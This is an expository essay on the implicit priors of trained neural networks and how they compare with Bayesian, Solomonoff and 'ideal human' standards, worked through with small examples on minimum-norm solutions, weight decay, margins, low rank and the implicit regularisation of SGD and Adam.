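# Implicit priors of neural networks and how they differ from ideal Bayesian beliefs

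## What does it mean to say that a trained network has a prior?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable settings, and training adjusts them until the function reproduces a set of known examples. Usually many different functions reproduce the examples equally well but give different outputs for other inputs, and training ends with one of them. The network's implicit prior is its tendency to end up with some functions rather than others. This tendency comes from the architecture, the initial settings and the training method, and nobody wrote it down. The word "prior" comes from Bayesian statistics, where it means the probability a reasoner gives to each hypothesis before seeing the data.

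Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described the resulting problem in a 2020 essay, *Learning the prior*. Someone may have a dataset D of questions with known answers, perhaps forecasts from the last few years, and want answers to a new set D*, perhaps questions about the coming years that matter for planning. The usual deep learning approach is to fit a model to D and apply it to D*. Christiano objects that this brings in a "somewhat strange prior" that depends on exactly how the fitting works. The result may be the model with the smallest l2 norm (roughly, the one whose parameters are smallest overall), the model that the training algorithm finds most easily, or the model most robust to dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Christiano thinks none of these comes close to the "ideal" beliefs of a human who has updated on D, so networks need more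 data than they should and can generalise in undesirable ways. Christiano came to see this as a safety problem and proposed learning a better prior to address it.

### Weights, loss and the solutions that fit

Researchers call the network's adjustable numbers weights, and fixing all of them fixes the function that the network computes. The loss is a number that measures how far the network's answers are from the correct ones. Gradient descent repeatedly makes the small change to the weights that would lower the loss fastest. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does the same with a small random batch of examples at each step, which takes much less computation.

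Suppose a network has two weights and the output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example is the input (1, 1) with the answer 2. Any pair of weights that sums to 2 fits perfectly, such as (2, 0), (1, 1) or (−5, 7). For the new input (1, 0), these pairs predict 2, 1 and −5. The network is overparameterised, meaning that it has more weights than the data can determine, and each perfectly fitting pair is called an interpolating solution. Gradient descent that starts from zero always changes both weights by the same amount here, because x₁ and x₂ are equal in the training example, so it arrives at (1, 1). This pair has the smallest l2 norm, √(w₁² + w₂²), of all the interpolating solutions, though the others fit the data equally well.

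Real networks have this freedom to a very large degree. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes a well-known 2017 experiment in which Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels in a standard image dataset with random ones. Popular networks still fitted the training set almost perfectly, though there was nothing to learn and their error on new images was high. With the true labels, the same networks fitted the training set and did well on new images. A good fit therefore cannot explain good generalisation, since these networks can fit even random labels. Zhang's group also switched off the usual methods for constraining a network, such as dropout and weight decay (which shrinks all weights slightly at every step), and accuracy on new images fell only a little. Evidently there was still some preference among the interpolating solutions,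 even though nobody had added one on purpose.

### Bayes' rule and two rules for three points

Bayes' rule states how a prior and data combine. For a hypothesis h and data D,

P(h | D) = P(D | h) × P(h) / P(D).

P(h) is the prior. P(D | h), the likelihood, is the probability of the data if h is true. Dividing by P(D) makes the results sum to one. The left-hand side, P(h | D), is the posterior, the probability of h once the data are in.

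Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give an example that can be worked by hand. An unknown function maps whole numbers from 0 to 18 to whole numbers in the same range, with arithmetic that wraps around at 19. It sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Two rules fit these observations but give different values at 0. The rule f₁(x) = x gives 0, while f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), whose extra term is zero only at the three observed points, gives 9. Both rules predict the observed values with certainty, so both have likelihood 1, and Bayes' rule leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. Someone who thought f₁ ninety-nine times as probable as f₂ before the observations still thinks so afterwards. An observation at x = 1 would distinguish the rules, because f₁ gives 1 there and f₂ gives 0.

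A learner with no preference among functions learns nothing from the three observations about the function's values elsewhere. About 288 quintillion functions agree with the observations, and they divide evenly over the nineteen possible values at 0, so a learner who starts with equal belief in every function gives each value probability 1/19. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same counting argument applies to learning from earlier tasks which preference to adopt, so some bias has to come from outside the data.

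Probability theory does not supply a prior. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) describes the mainstream Bayesian view, on which rationality requires coherent degrees of belief and updating by Bayes' rule but allows any coherent prior.

### What kind of prior, and what kind of answer

Ordinary training returns one setting of the weights, whereas Bayes' rule returns a probability for every hypothesis. These can lead to different predictions. Suppose only three rules fit the data, with posterior probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the most probable rule predicts 0 while the other two predict 9. A learner who keeps only the most probable rule (the maximum a posteriori estimate) predicts 0, while one who averages over the whole posterior gives 9 a probability of 0.6.

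Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studies looped networks, which apply the same block of computation repeatedly and can in principle run any program. Musat proves that the minimum weight norm needed to compute a function, suitably scaled, grows like K / log K, where K is the length of the shortest program for that function. A network at the global minimum of its loss, with a well-calibrated penalty on large weights, therefore compresses the data about as well as the best single hypothesis under a prior that favours short programs. The match does not seem to extend to the full posterior. When Musat drew the weights independently at random in ever larger networks, either networks with small weights became vanishingly rare or nearly all the networks never produced any output. This negative result is partial, and the theorem concerns the best possible solution,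 which training may not reach.

A prior can be defined over a network's weights or over the functions the network computes. For example, a network might compute w₁w₂x, where each weight can be −1, 0 or 1 and the nine possible pairs of weights are equally likely. Five pairs have a product of 0, two have a product of 1 and two have a product of −1. The uniform prior over weights therefore gives the flat line a probability of 5/9 and each sloping line 2/9. Predictions depend only on the function, so the prior over functions determines how the network generalises, and a simple distribution over weights can strongly favour some functions over others.

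Some statistical models, such as Gaussian processes, specify a distribution over functions directly rather than through weights. A Gaussian process does this with a formula called a kernel, which encodes how smooth the functions are and over what distance they vary. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses kernels to measure a language model's implicit preference. The study gives the model example points from an unknown function, records its next prediction, and finds which kernel would have made that prediction most probable. The best-fitting kernel summarizes the model's preference, but only as well as the kernels tested allow.

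### Three standards of comparison

Whether a trained network falls short depends on the standard used to judge it. The least demanding standard is exact Bayesian updating of the network's own prior over functions. This prior is how often each function appears when the weights are drawn at random from the distribution used at initialisation, and applying Bayes' rule to it gives a posterior. Training approximates Bayesian inference if it produces each function with roughly the probability that the posterior assigns to it. This comparison does not test whether the prior was sensible.

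Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, is a more ambitious standard. It treats every computer program as a hypothesis and gives an n-bit program a prior weight of about 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs get more weight. Its appeal is that its total log loss exceeds that of any n-bit program by at most n bits, however much data there is. This holds because the mixture of all programs gives any data at least 2⁻ⁿ times the probability that the n-bit program gives them.

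No computer can carry this out. Sterkenburg summarises an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam that, for any computable predictor, one can compute a sequence that defeats it by choosing, at each step, a bit to which the predictor gave a probability of at most one half. The ideal also depends on the programming language used to measure description length. Switching languages changes the length of the shortest description by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large for any particular finite sequence. Ebtekar and colleagues respond by measuring length relative to everything the learner already has access to. Another predictor can then do substantially better only if its code already contains extra information about the data. Ebtekar and colleagues think current AI systems may roughly approximate this ideal, but they call the evidence preliminary. Sterkenburg doubts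 that favouring simplicity contributes to the guarantee of eventual success, because that guarantee depends on giving every hypothesis in the class some weight, and a prior can do that without favouring short programs.

Christiano's own standard is ideal human beliefs, meaning what a careful person would conclude after learning everything relevant from the same data. No actual person meets this standard, because D may hold billions of examples and people are forgetful and biased. It also has no formula, so it is the hardest of the three standards to test a network against. But it is the one that bears on whether people would endorse a network's conclusions, and a network could match its own posterior perfectly, or come close to Solomonoff's, and still fail to meet it.

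A network can miss these standards by updating wrongly or by starting from a poor prior. In the example with nineteen numbers, the learner that gives every function equal probability updates correctly but still predicts at chance. Another learner might start with a sensible preference for f₁, observe that the function sends 1 to 0, and still believe f₁. Both do badly on new cases, and we couldn't tell why from their error rates alone. More exact Bayesian inference would fix the second learner's problem but wouldn't help the first.

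Describing a network's prior as a preference for simplicity does not show that the prior is good. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that classical learning theory proves that a learner restricted to a small class of functions will probably do about as well on new data as on its training data. Recent explanations of deep learning appeal instead to the simplicity of the individual function that training selects, meaning its small norm, its smoothness or its short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for this kind of simplicity, and they argue that the word "simplicity" hides a substantive assumption about the world or the data.

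### Where the prior matters most

Classical learning theory assumes that training examples and later cases are drawn independently from the same distribution. Under that assumption, the main effect of a poor prior is that the learner needs more data. Additional samples rule out more of the wrong functions, and held-out data gives an unbiased estimate of future error. Both safeguards weaken under distribution shift, when later cases differ in kind from the training data. If every training input is 4, 8 or 11, no amount of data will distinguish f₁ from f₂, and both will score perfectly on held-out inputs. They differ only on other inputs, such as 0.

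Christiano's argument relies on this contrast. In a simple version of the proposal, people study D and make forecasts for randomly chosen questions in D*, and a network learns to predict their forecasts for the remaining questions. A commenter asked whether the network's strange prior would still matter, since the network has to generalise from the sampled forecasts to the others. Christiano replied that one can draw as many independent samples as one wants from the same distribution, D*, and that "neural nets are fine in that regime". People apply what they learned from D to the questions in D*, and the network only interpolates between their answers. A later commenter objected that two architectures trained on the same human answers would still differ somewhat in their outputs, so the network's own bias remained. That is right for any finite sample, though the differences should shrink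 as the sample grows.

A more serious objection concerned rare failures. Suppose a network trains on N human answers, then handles 10N further questions from the same pool, with a probability of 1/(10N) of giving a catastrophic answer each time. It has about a 90% chance of giving no such answer in training and about a 63% chance of giving at least one in use. Its average accuracy would look excellent throughout. A network that never gives such answers would fit the training data just as well, so the choice between them depends on the prior even though the distribution has not shifted. Christiano conceded that sampling from D* only bounds average quality, and that failures too rare to appear in training need some other treatment. The defence was that without trustworthy answers for D*, nobody could tell good behaviour from bad, so even average quality could not be assured.

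## What does choosing the smallest weights assume about the world?

In linear regression the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, so small weights mean that no input has a large effect. Choosing the smallest weights that fit the data is therefore a guess that the world works this way. It attributes an observed output partly to each input that could have contributed to it. The guess may be wrong, and it changes with the units used to record the inputs.

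### Why gradient descent ends at the smallest weights

If the loss on one example with input x and correct answer y is ½(w·x − y)², where w·x is the weighted sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and so on, then the gradient is (w·x − y)x, which is the input vector multiplied by the current error. With several examples, the gradient is a sum of such terms. So when gradient descent starts from zero, the weights are always a sum of multiples of the training inputs. The set of all such sums is called the span of the data.

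Only one interpolating solution lies in the span of the training inputs, and it is the smallest. If w lies in the span and fits every example, and w + v also fits every example, then v·x = 0 for each training input x. Since w is a linear combination of those inputs, v is perpendicular to w. By Pythagoras, ‖w + v‖² = ‖w‖² + ‖v‖², which is larger than ‖w‖² unless v is zero.

*Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) shows that training from zero leads to the same end point whatever the step size, batch size or amount of momentum (carrying part of the previous step into the next), as long as it reaches zero loss. Plain gradient descent that starts at some other setting w₀ ends at the interpolating solution closest to w₀, so the initial weights act as a best guess made before the data arrive. An input that was zero in every training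 example therefore keeps its initial weight. If training started from zero, that input has no effect on the model's predictions.

### One observation and several answers

Suppose a model with two weights is trained on one example, with input (1, 2) and output 5. Every pair of weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits it. Gradient descent from zero with a step size of 0.1 moves first to (0.5, 1), then to (0.75, 1.5), halving the error each time. It converges to (1, 2), which has an l2 norm of √5, about 2.24, the smallest of any solution.

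The l1 norm adds up the absolute values of the weights instead of their squares. By that measure (1, 2) has size 3, and the smallest solution is (0, 2.5), with size 2.5. Both solutions fit the observation equally well, but for the new input (1, 0) the smallest l2 solution predicts 1 and the smallest l1 solution predicts 0. In the l2 solution, both inputs affect the output, with weights proportional to their sizes. In the l1 solution, only the second input does, which would be the better guess in a field where most factors have no effect.

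Exact Bayesian updating also gives the uncertainty of the prediction. If the prior on each weight is an independent Gaussian (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1, and the observation has no noise, then the observation fixes the part of the weight vector along (1, 2) and leaves the perpendicular part with its prior variance of 1. The posterior mean is therefore (1, 2), the same as the trained model's weights. But four fifths of the squared length of the new input (1, 0) lies in the perpendicular direction, so the prediction of 1 has a variance of 0.8. A 95% interval runs from about −0.75 to 2.75 and includes the l1 answer.

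Training keeps the mean of 1 and discards the variance of 0.8. It discards more information for the input (2, −1), which is perpendicular to the one observed. The Bayesian prediction there has mean 0 and variance 5, the same as before the observation, because the observation gives no information about this input. The trained model also outputs 0, but nothing in its output shows that this number is only its starting assumption.

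The l1 solution also has a Bayesian reading, as the most probable setting of the weights under a Laplace prior. This prior's density is proportional to e^(−|w|) for each weight, so it peaks sharply at zero. But averaging over the whole posterior gives a prediction of about 1.06 for (1, 0), not 0, because most of the probability lies at positive values of w₁ even though the peak is at zero. Someone who held the Laplace prior would therefore predict something close to the l2 answer. A single best-fitting solution can thus give a different prediction from the belief used to justify it.

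### Weight decay as a Gaussian prior

People who train networks often add an explicit preference for small weights to whatever preference gradient descent already has. The oldest way is an l2 penalty, which adds (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss. Its Bayesian interpretation follows from taking logarithms in Bayes' rule. Under a Gaussian prior with variance σ² on each weight, the negative logarithm of the posterior is

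−log P(D | w) + ‖w‖² / (2σ²) + constant.

If the loss is the first term, the penalised loss with λ = 1/σ² is the same expression, so the weights that minimise it are the most probable weights under the prior. With λ = 1 and noise of variance 1, the one-observation example gives the weights (0.83, 1.67), which predict 4.17 for the training input instead of 5. As λ falls towards zero, the weights approach (1, 2).

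Training code usually averages the loss over the N examples, and a penalty of strength λ on the average loss matches a prior variance of 1/(Nλ). Keeping λ fixed while collecting more data therefore narrows the supposed prior. A belief held before seeing the data cannot change in this way.

The correspondence does not hold for modern optimisers such as Adam. Weight decay in its original form multiplies every weight by a number slightly below one at each step. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) shows that for plain SGD this is the same as an l2 penalty, once the penalty is adjusted for the step size. The two are not equivalent for Adam, which divides each weight's step by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients usually are. If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam divides the penalty's gradient too, so weights with large gradients shrink less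 than the others. The paper's alternative, AdamW, shrinks every weight by the same fraction, separately from the gradient step. Loshchilov and Hutter prove that no l2 penalty reproduces AdamW's steps.

AdamW's weight decay doesn't correspond to any fixed prior, because its divisors are computed from gradients, which depend on the data, and change at every step. If the divisors stayed constant, the decay would be equivalent to penalizing each squared weight in proportion to its divisor. A weight whose gradients are typically a hundred times larger than another's would then have a prior variance a hundred times smaller.

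Nevertheless, Loshchilov and Hutter found that the change reduced test error on image recognition by about 15% relative to Adam with an l2 penalty. According to the textbook *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026), AdamW is now the default in many software frameworks, often with λ = 0.01. In *Cautious Weight Decay* (2025), Chen, Li and colleagues give an analysis suggesting that AdamW minimises the loss subject to a limit of 1/λ on the absolute value of each weight, though they don't prove that it converges. The Bayesian counterpart of this limit is a uniform prior over a box. With λ = 0.01 the limit is 100, so (1, 2), (0, 2.5) and (−5, 5) all lie inside the box and the prior favours none of them. Weights in trained networks are usually far smaller than 100, so the limit alone probably explains little of AdamW's benefit.

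Another Bayesian account, which Loshchilov and Hutter credit to Laurence Aitchison, treats training as continually estimating the best value of each weight, which shifts as the other weights change. Decoupled decay then amounts to assuming that this value drifts a little towards zero between steps. This account justifies decoupled decay by an assumption about the course of training rather than a prior over hypotheses about the world.

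The Gaussian reading of weight decay remains a rule of thumb. *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (2026) treats AdamW's weight decay coefficient λ as a Gaussian prior with variance 1/λ on each weight, and compares AdamW's results with those of a Bayesian method. AdamW's results varied widely between test problems. Some runs came close to the Bayes-optimal value because the decay happened to suit the true function, but only an exhaustive search could have identified those runs.

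A much vaguer preference for small weights can also help. Chen and colleagues shrink a weight only when the optimiser's own step moves it towards zero. Training then minimises the original loss and settles where no other nearby minimiser has every weight at least as close to zero. In the one-observation example, every point between (0, 2.5) and (5, 0) meets this condition, so the prediction for (1, 0) can be anything from 0 to 5. The rule still generally gave lower final loss than standard weight decay in language models of up to 2 billion parameters.

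### Units and parameterisation

The smallest solution depends on how people write the problem down. Suppose someone records the second input of the example in different units, so that 2 becomes 0.5 or 20. The observation is the same, and so is the new case (1, 0), since zero is zero in any of these units. The predictions for it are not:

| Second input recorded as | Smallest l2 norm predicts | Smallest l1 norm predicts |
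|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0 |

An input recorded in larger numbers needs a smaller weight to produce the same effect, so choosing the smallest weights makes the model rely on it more. In Bayesian terms, a standard Gaussian prior on each weight gives a 95% chance that one extra unit of an input changes the output by less than 2, which is a different belief if the unit is a metre than if it is a centimetre. Practitioners often rescale all inputs to the same typical size. This removes the dependence on units but introduces the assumption that the usual variation in each input matters about equally.

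Changing how the weights enter the function has a similar effect. Suppose a network computes the same weighted sum but stores each weight as a square, w₁ = z₁² and w₂ = z₂², and trains z₁ and z₂ in very small steps from a starting value of 0.01. Each z grows at a rate proportional to its own size and to its input. Because its input is twice as large, z₂ grows twice as fast relative to its size, and its lead compounds. Training ends near w = (0.016, 2.49) and predicts 0.016 for (1, 0), close to the l1 answer. An explicit l2 penalty on z also favors the l1 answer, because z₁² + z₂² equals w₁ + w₂, the l1 norm of the original weights. Choosing small weights therefore favors different solutions depending on whether the network is written in terms of w or z, even though both versions can represent every solution that matters here.

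Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that the choice of parameterisation is part of the inductive bias, so anyone justifying a preference for low norm must do so for a particular parameterisation. The example supports this, because the size of a solution does not by itself favour 1 over 0.016.

### Classification and the largest margin

In classification, the smallest solution may not exist. Suppose a weighted sum can separate two classes perfectly, giving positive scores to one and negative scores to the other. The usual logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is an example's score in the correct direction, falls as m grows but never reaches zero. Doubling weights that separate the classes doubles every score and lowers the loss, so gradient descent makes the weights larger without limit. The boundary between the classes depends only on the direction of the weight vector.

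Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) prove in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that this direction converges to the one with the largest margin, the greatest distance between the boundary and the nearest training example. An example's influence on the weights shrinks exponentially as its score grows, so if the nearest example has a score of 10 and another has a score of 20, the nearest has about 22,000 times as much influence. In the end only the nearest examples affect the direction, which becomes a combination of their inputs. It is also the direction of the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1, so the largest margin plays the same role here as the smallest norm does in regression.

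Choosing the smallest weights amounts to believing that a gap separates the classes and that cases close to a known example share its label. What counts as close again depends on the units, and on less visible choices. For example, if a negative case is at −2 and a positive one is at 4, the boundary with the largest margin is at the midpoint, 1. To let the boundary move away from zero, programmers commonly add a constant input of 1 with its own weight. Soudry and colleagues point out that the norm that gradient descent minimizes then includes this weight. Here, that puts the boundary at 0.5 instead.

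The direction of the weights converges very slowly. The loss falls roughly as 1/t after t steps, but the distance from the largest-margin direction falls only as 1/log t, so halving that distance requires squaring the number of steps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training as a long period in which the weights grow while their direction slowly turns. This may explain why accuracy on new data can improve long after a network classifies every training example correctly. When training stops in practice, the network may still be some way from the theoretical limit.

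The theorem is weaker for deep networks. Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li extended it to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. In these networks, any direction that training approaches satisfies the first-order conditions for a largest margin, but it may not have the largest margin overall. According to *Position* (2026), Lyu and Li also saw a smoothed version of the margin grow steadily when they trained small networks on standard image datasets. The norm that measures the margin depends on the optimiser, and Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, prove results of this kind for norms other than l2.

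Researchers dispute whether a large margin explains good generalisation. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) argues that when there are more inputs than examples, infinitely many directions classify the training data correctly, gradient descent picks the one with the largest margin, and standard theorems guarantee small error for large margins. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that these theorems use the norm or the margin to single out a whole class of models, and that the guarantees are typically vacuous for networks that fit their data perfectly. The survey's argument is sound when the margin is large compared with the spread of the data, and whether it is depends on the problem, not on gradient descent.

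### Depth and low rank

The squared weights above are a simple case of a network with two layers, since each effective weight is a product of two stored ones. Researchers study the general case through matrix completion, where the task is to fill in the missing cells of a table. For example, the table might have a row for each viewer, a column for each film and ratings in a few of the cells. If a few shared tastes explain the ratings, each row is a mixture of the same few basic rows, and the number of basic rows needed is the table's rank. The table's singular values measure the strength of these underlying patterns, and only a few of them are nonzero when the rank is low.

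A linear network represents the table as a product of N matrices, one for each layer, and gradient descent adjusts them to match the known cells. Nothing restricts the table's rank, but training from small initial weights tends to find low-rank tables. Gunasekar's group conjectured in 2017 that training minimises the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. If so, the result would be similar to the l1 solution, but it would minimise the total size of the patterns that make up the table instead of the total size of individual weights.

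Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019) tested the conjecture in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, using 100 by 100 tables of rank 5 or 10. When many cells were known, networks of every depth approached the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, which was also the true table. When fewer cells were known, the conjecture failed. The networks found tables with a larger nuclear norm but a lower effective rank (a smoothed count of the patterns), and they reconstructed the missing cells more accurately than minimising the nuclear norm did. These effects were stronger in networks of three or four layers than in networks of two.

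Their analysis of the training dynamics explains the effect of depth. For the same pull from the data, a singular value σ, which measures the strength of a pattern, changes at a rate proportional to σ^(2 − 2/N) in a network with N layers. With one layer the exponent is zero and all patterns move equally fast. With two layers a pattern of strength 0.01 moves 100 times more slowly than one of strength 1, and with three layers about 460 times more slowly. The strong patterns therefore fit the data while the weak ones are still near zero. The implicit prior is that a few strong patterns account for most of the data, which is plausible for film ratings but wrong for a subject in which many weak influences add up.

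*Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (Razin and Cohen, 2020) shows that no other norm describes this preference either, using a table of four cells. The top right and bottom left cells are 1, the bottom right is 0, and the top left is unknown. To keep any norm near its minimum, the unknown cell must stay within a bounded range, and the common norms are smallest when it is exactly 0. But under idealised training, with infinitely small steps and layers of matching size at the start, the determinant of the table never changes sign. The determinant is the product of the top left and bottom right cells minus the product of the other two. If it starts positive, as it does for half of random initialisations, the first product must stay larger than the second, which approaches 1 as training fits the known cells. Since the bottom right cell approaches 0, the unknown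 cell must grow to infinity, and every norm grows with it.

Meanwhile the effective rank falls towards 1, its lower limit. A similar result holds when the bottom right cell is not exactly zero. If it is 0.1, training from a positive determinant puts at least 10 in the unknown cell, where the smallest l2 norm would put 0. Razin and Cohen's experiments with small but finite steps showed the same growth, and they suggest that training minimises rank instead of a norm. *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (Razin, 2024) later gave theoretical support for a similar tendency in tensors, which are tables with more than two dimensions. These systems are much simpler than the networks in use, but they show that the small-norm account of linear regression does not always extend to models with more layers.

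### Small weights and short programs

Musat's theorem allows a far more ambitious interpretation of the preference for small weights, because it relates the smallest weights that compute a function to the length K of the function's shortest program. The exact form of the theorem covers looped versions of the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, with a growing memory. Each weight is a multiple of a fixed number δ, up to some maximum. Let m be the smallest possible sum of squared weights for a network that computes the function, divided by δ². Then the ratio of m to K / log₂ K approaches 1 as K grows. The same holds for the l1 norm and other powers.

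The proof turns networks into programs and programs into networks. In the first direction, each non-zero weight adds at least 1 to the scaled sum, so a network with sum m has at most m non-zero weights. A program can leave out the neurons that do nothing and list the remaining weights, using about log₂ m bits for each weight's position and a constant number of bits per unit of m for the values. The shortest program therefore cannot be much longer than m log₂ m bits. For example, a network with a million non-zero weights of the smallest size corresponds to a program of about 20 million bits or less.

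The other direction requires showing that a network can store a program just as compactly. Musat writes the program into the pattern of zero and non-zero entries in a large, mostly empty matrix. Choosing which k of the b² entries are non-zero can encode at least k log₂(b²/k) bits, so with suitable sizes each non-zero weight encodes close to log₂ K bits through its position alone. A small circuit with a row counter and a column counter reads the matrix entry by entry, and a simulator of fixed size runs the resulting program. As K grows, the circuit and the simulator become negligible compared with the stored pattern.

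Musat also derives a bound on the error rate for new data. If a network with scaled sum m fits n independent examples perfectly and always halts, its error rate on further examples is, with high probability, below roughly (m log₂ m)/n plus smaller terms. For the network with a million weights, guaranteeing an error rate below 10% would take at least 200 million examples. The bound connects a trained network's norm to its performance, but only if a network that small fits the data. As Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss for similar bounds, it is tight only when the models that fit are compressible, which is an assumption about the learning problem.

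The theorem also covers only architectures that can run any program. For ordinary residual networks, Musat points to a related result by Arthur Jacot that uses the size of a logical circuit instead of program length. Musat's proof that the global optimum compresses the data well also assumes a penalty whose strength depends on the length of the data's best available description. Training cannot always reach that optimum. No algorithm can compute K, even approximately, so no training method can find the smallest network for every function.

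The theorem also doesn't show that a Gaussian prior over the weights behaves like a prior over programs. The results for randomly drawn weights are discouraging, and Musat points out that no prior can fall exponentially with the scaled norm, because the number of functions grows faster than any such penalty shrinks, so the probabilities would add up to infinity. Musat leaves open whether random weights whose total norm grows without limit could still produce a sensible distribution over programs.

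## Which solutions do SGD, Adam and Muon prefer?

SGD tends to fit the strongest patterns in the data first and the weak ones later, if they are still needed to fit the data. Adam changes every weight by a similar amount, and Muon, a newer optimiser for weight matrices, strengthens every pattern at a similar rate. The three can therefore reach different solutions on the same data, and which solution generalises best depends on whether the strongest patterns are the ones that help predict new data. Step size and the random choice of batches also affect the solution, though researchers dispute how much.

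### Large steps

In linear regression, gradient descent from zero reaches the same solution whatever the step size. In networks whose weights multiply each other, the step size can change the solution. *Implicit Gradient Regularization* (Barrett and Dherin, 2020) analyzes this effect for gradient descent on the whole training set.

If the steps were infinitely small, the weights would follow a smooth curve called gradient flow, which heads straight downhill at every point. A real step keeps to the direction that was downhill at its start, so it leaves the curve wherever the slope changes. For a loss E with gradient ∇E and matrix of second derivatives H, gradient flow moves the weights in time h by

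−h∇E + (h²/2)H∇E + smaller terms,

whereas a real step of size h moves them by exactly −h∇E. The difference is −(h²/2)H∇E. Since the gradient of ‖∇E‖² is 2H∇E, adding (h/4)‖∇E‖² to the loss would shift the flow by this same amount. Gradient descent with step h therefore approximately follows gradient flow on the modified loss

E + (h/4)‖∇E‖².

Each gradient descent step differs from gradient flow on the penalized loss by order h³, compared with h² for gradient flow on the original loss. The penalty appears only when the steps are compared with gradient flow on the original loss. In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026), an experiment to recover this known term from a network's updates therefore has to use that flow as its baseline. Comparing a full-batch step with −h∇E would show no penalty, because the two are equal.

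Barrett and Dherin illustrate the effect with a model that has two weights, a and b, and the output abx. Suppose the only training example has input 1 and output 1, so every pair with ab = 1 fits, and training starts at (3, 1). Training ends near (2.85, 0.35) with very small steps, near (2.79, 0.36) with steps of size 0.1, and near (2.49, 0.40) with steps of size 0.2. The squared gradient here is proportional to a² + b² for a given loss, so larger steps lead to a smaller a² + b². All three end points compute the same function, f(x) = x, so the step size in this model affects the final weights but not the predictions.

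In larger networks it can change predictions too. Barrett and Dherin trained networks on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and found that larger steps led to flatter solutions with lower test error. Adding the penalty to the loss explicitly also raised accuracy on CIFAR-10, which suggests that the gain comes from the penalty rather than from some other effect of large steps. Their theory holds only for moderate step sizes. It also doesn't explain how training might escape a bad local minimum, because every local minimum of the original loss remains one in the modified loss.

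Some apparent effects of the learning rate (the step size) may reflect how far training has progressed. In *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared small networks at the same training loss instead of after the same number of steps, and most of the learning rate's effect disappeared. They mainly measured how updates spread across weights and examples, rather than accuracy on new cases, so the result is more a reason to compare networks at equal loss than a refutation of the learning rate's effects.

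### Random batches

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extended the analysis to the random batches of SGD, assuming that each pass through the data uses every example once. Averaged over all possible orders of the batches, the weights stay close to gradient flow on a loss with the extra term

(h/4) × the average over batches of ‖gradient of the batch's loss‖².

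SGD's penalty differs from that of full-batch gradient descent because it squares each batch's gradient before averaging. Suppose there are two batches, and at some setting of a single weight their gradients are 3 and −3. The full gradient is 0, so the penalty for full-batch gradient descent is also 0. The penalty for SGD is (h/4) × 9, because both squared gradients are 9. SGD therefore favours regions where the gradients of different examples are small or similar. When batches are small and the gradients vary enough between examples, the strength of the penalty is proportional to the step size divided by the batch size, so halving the batch size has about the same effect as doubling the step size.

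Smith and colleagues found that networks trained with small steps could match the test accuracy of those trained with larger steps when this penalty was added to the loss. The derivation is less secure than the experiment because it assumes that the step size multiplied by the number of batches is small. For 50,000 images, batches of 128 and a step size of 0.1, this product is about 39. Smith and colleagues call the approximation extreme, and the terms they leave out may matter at practical step sizes.

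This penalty depends on the training data, so it is not strictly a prior. It also doesn't directly favour one interpolating solution over another, because once a network fits every example exactly, every batch's gradient is zero and so is the penalty. It influences which solution training reaches only by changing the path training takes. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) later applied the same kind of analysis to Adam and to RMSProp, an older optimiser that also rescales the step for each weight.

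### Flat minima

Researchers often summarise these effects by saying that SGD finds flat minima. A minimum is flat if the loss stays low over a wide region of surrounding weights, and sharp if small changes to the weights raise it a lot. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued in 1997 that flat minima generalise better because their weights can be written with few digits and still fit the data, which gives the solution a short description. A similar Bayesian argument is that if the prior varies slowly over the weights, a wide region of good fit contains more posterior probability than a narrow one. This does not show that SGD ends up in each region as often as its posterior probability would predict. In 2016 Nitish Keskar and colleagues reported that training with large batches led to sharper minima and worse generalisation than training with small batches.

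The model with output abx shows a problem with this idea. At a minimum with ab = 1 and training input 1, the total curvature of the loss is a² + b². This is 2 at (1, 1) and about 10,000 at (100, 0.01), although both settings compute f(x) = x. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) proves that the same thing happens in networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying the weights that enter a layer of ReLUs by a positive number α, and dividing the weights that leave it by α, changes none of the network's outputs, but a suitable α can make almost any minimum arbitrarily sharp. Measuring flatness by the volume of the low-loss region does not help, because Dinh and colleagues show that this volume is infinite for every minimum they consider.

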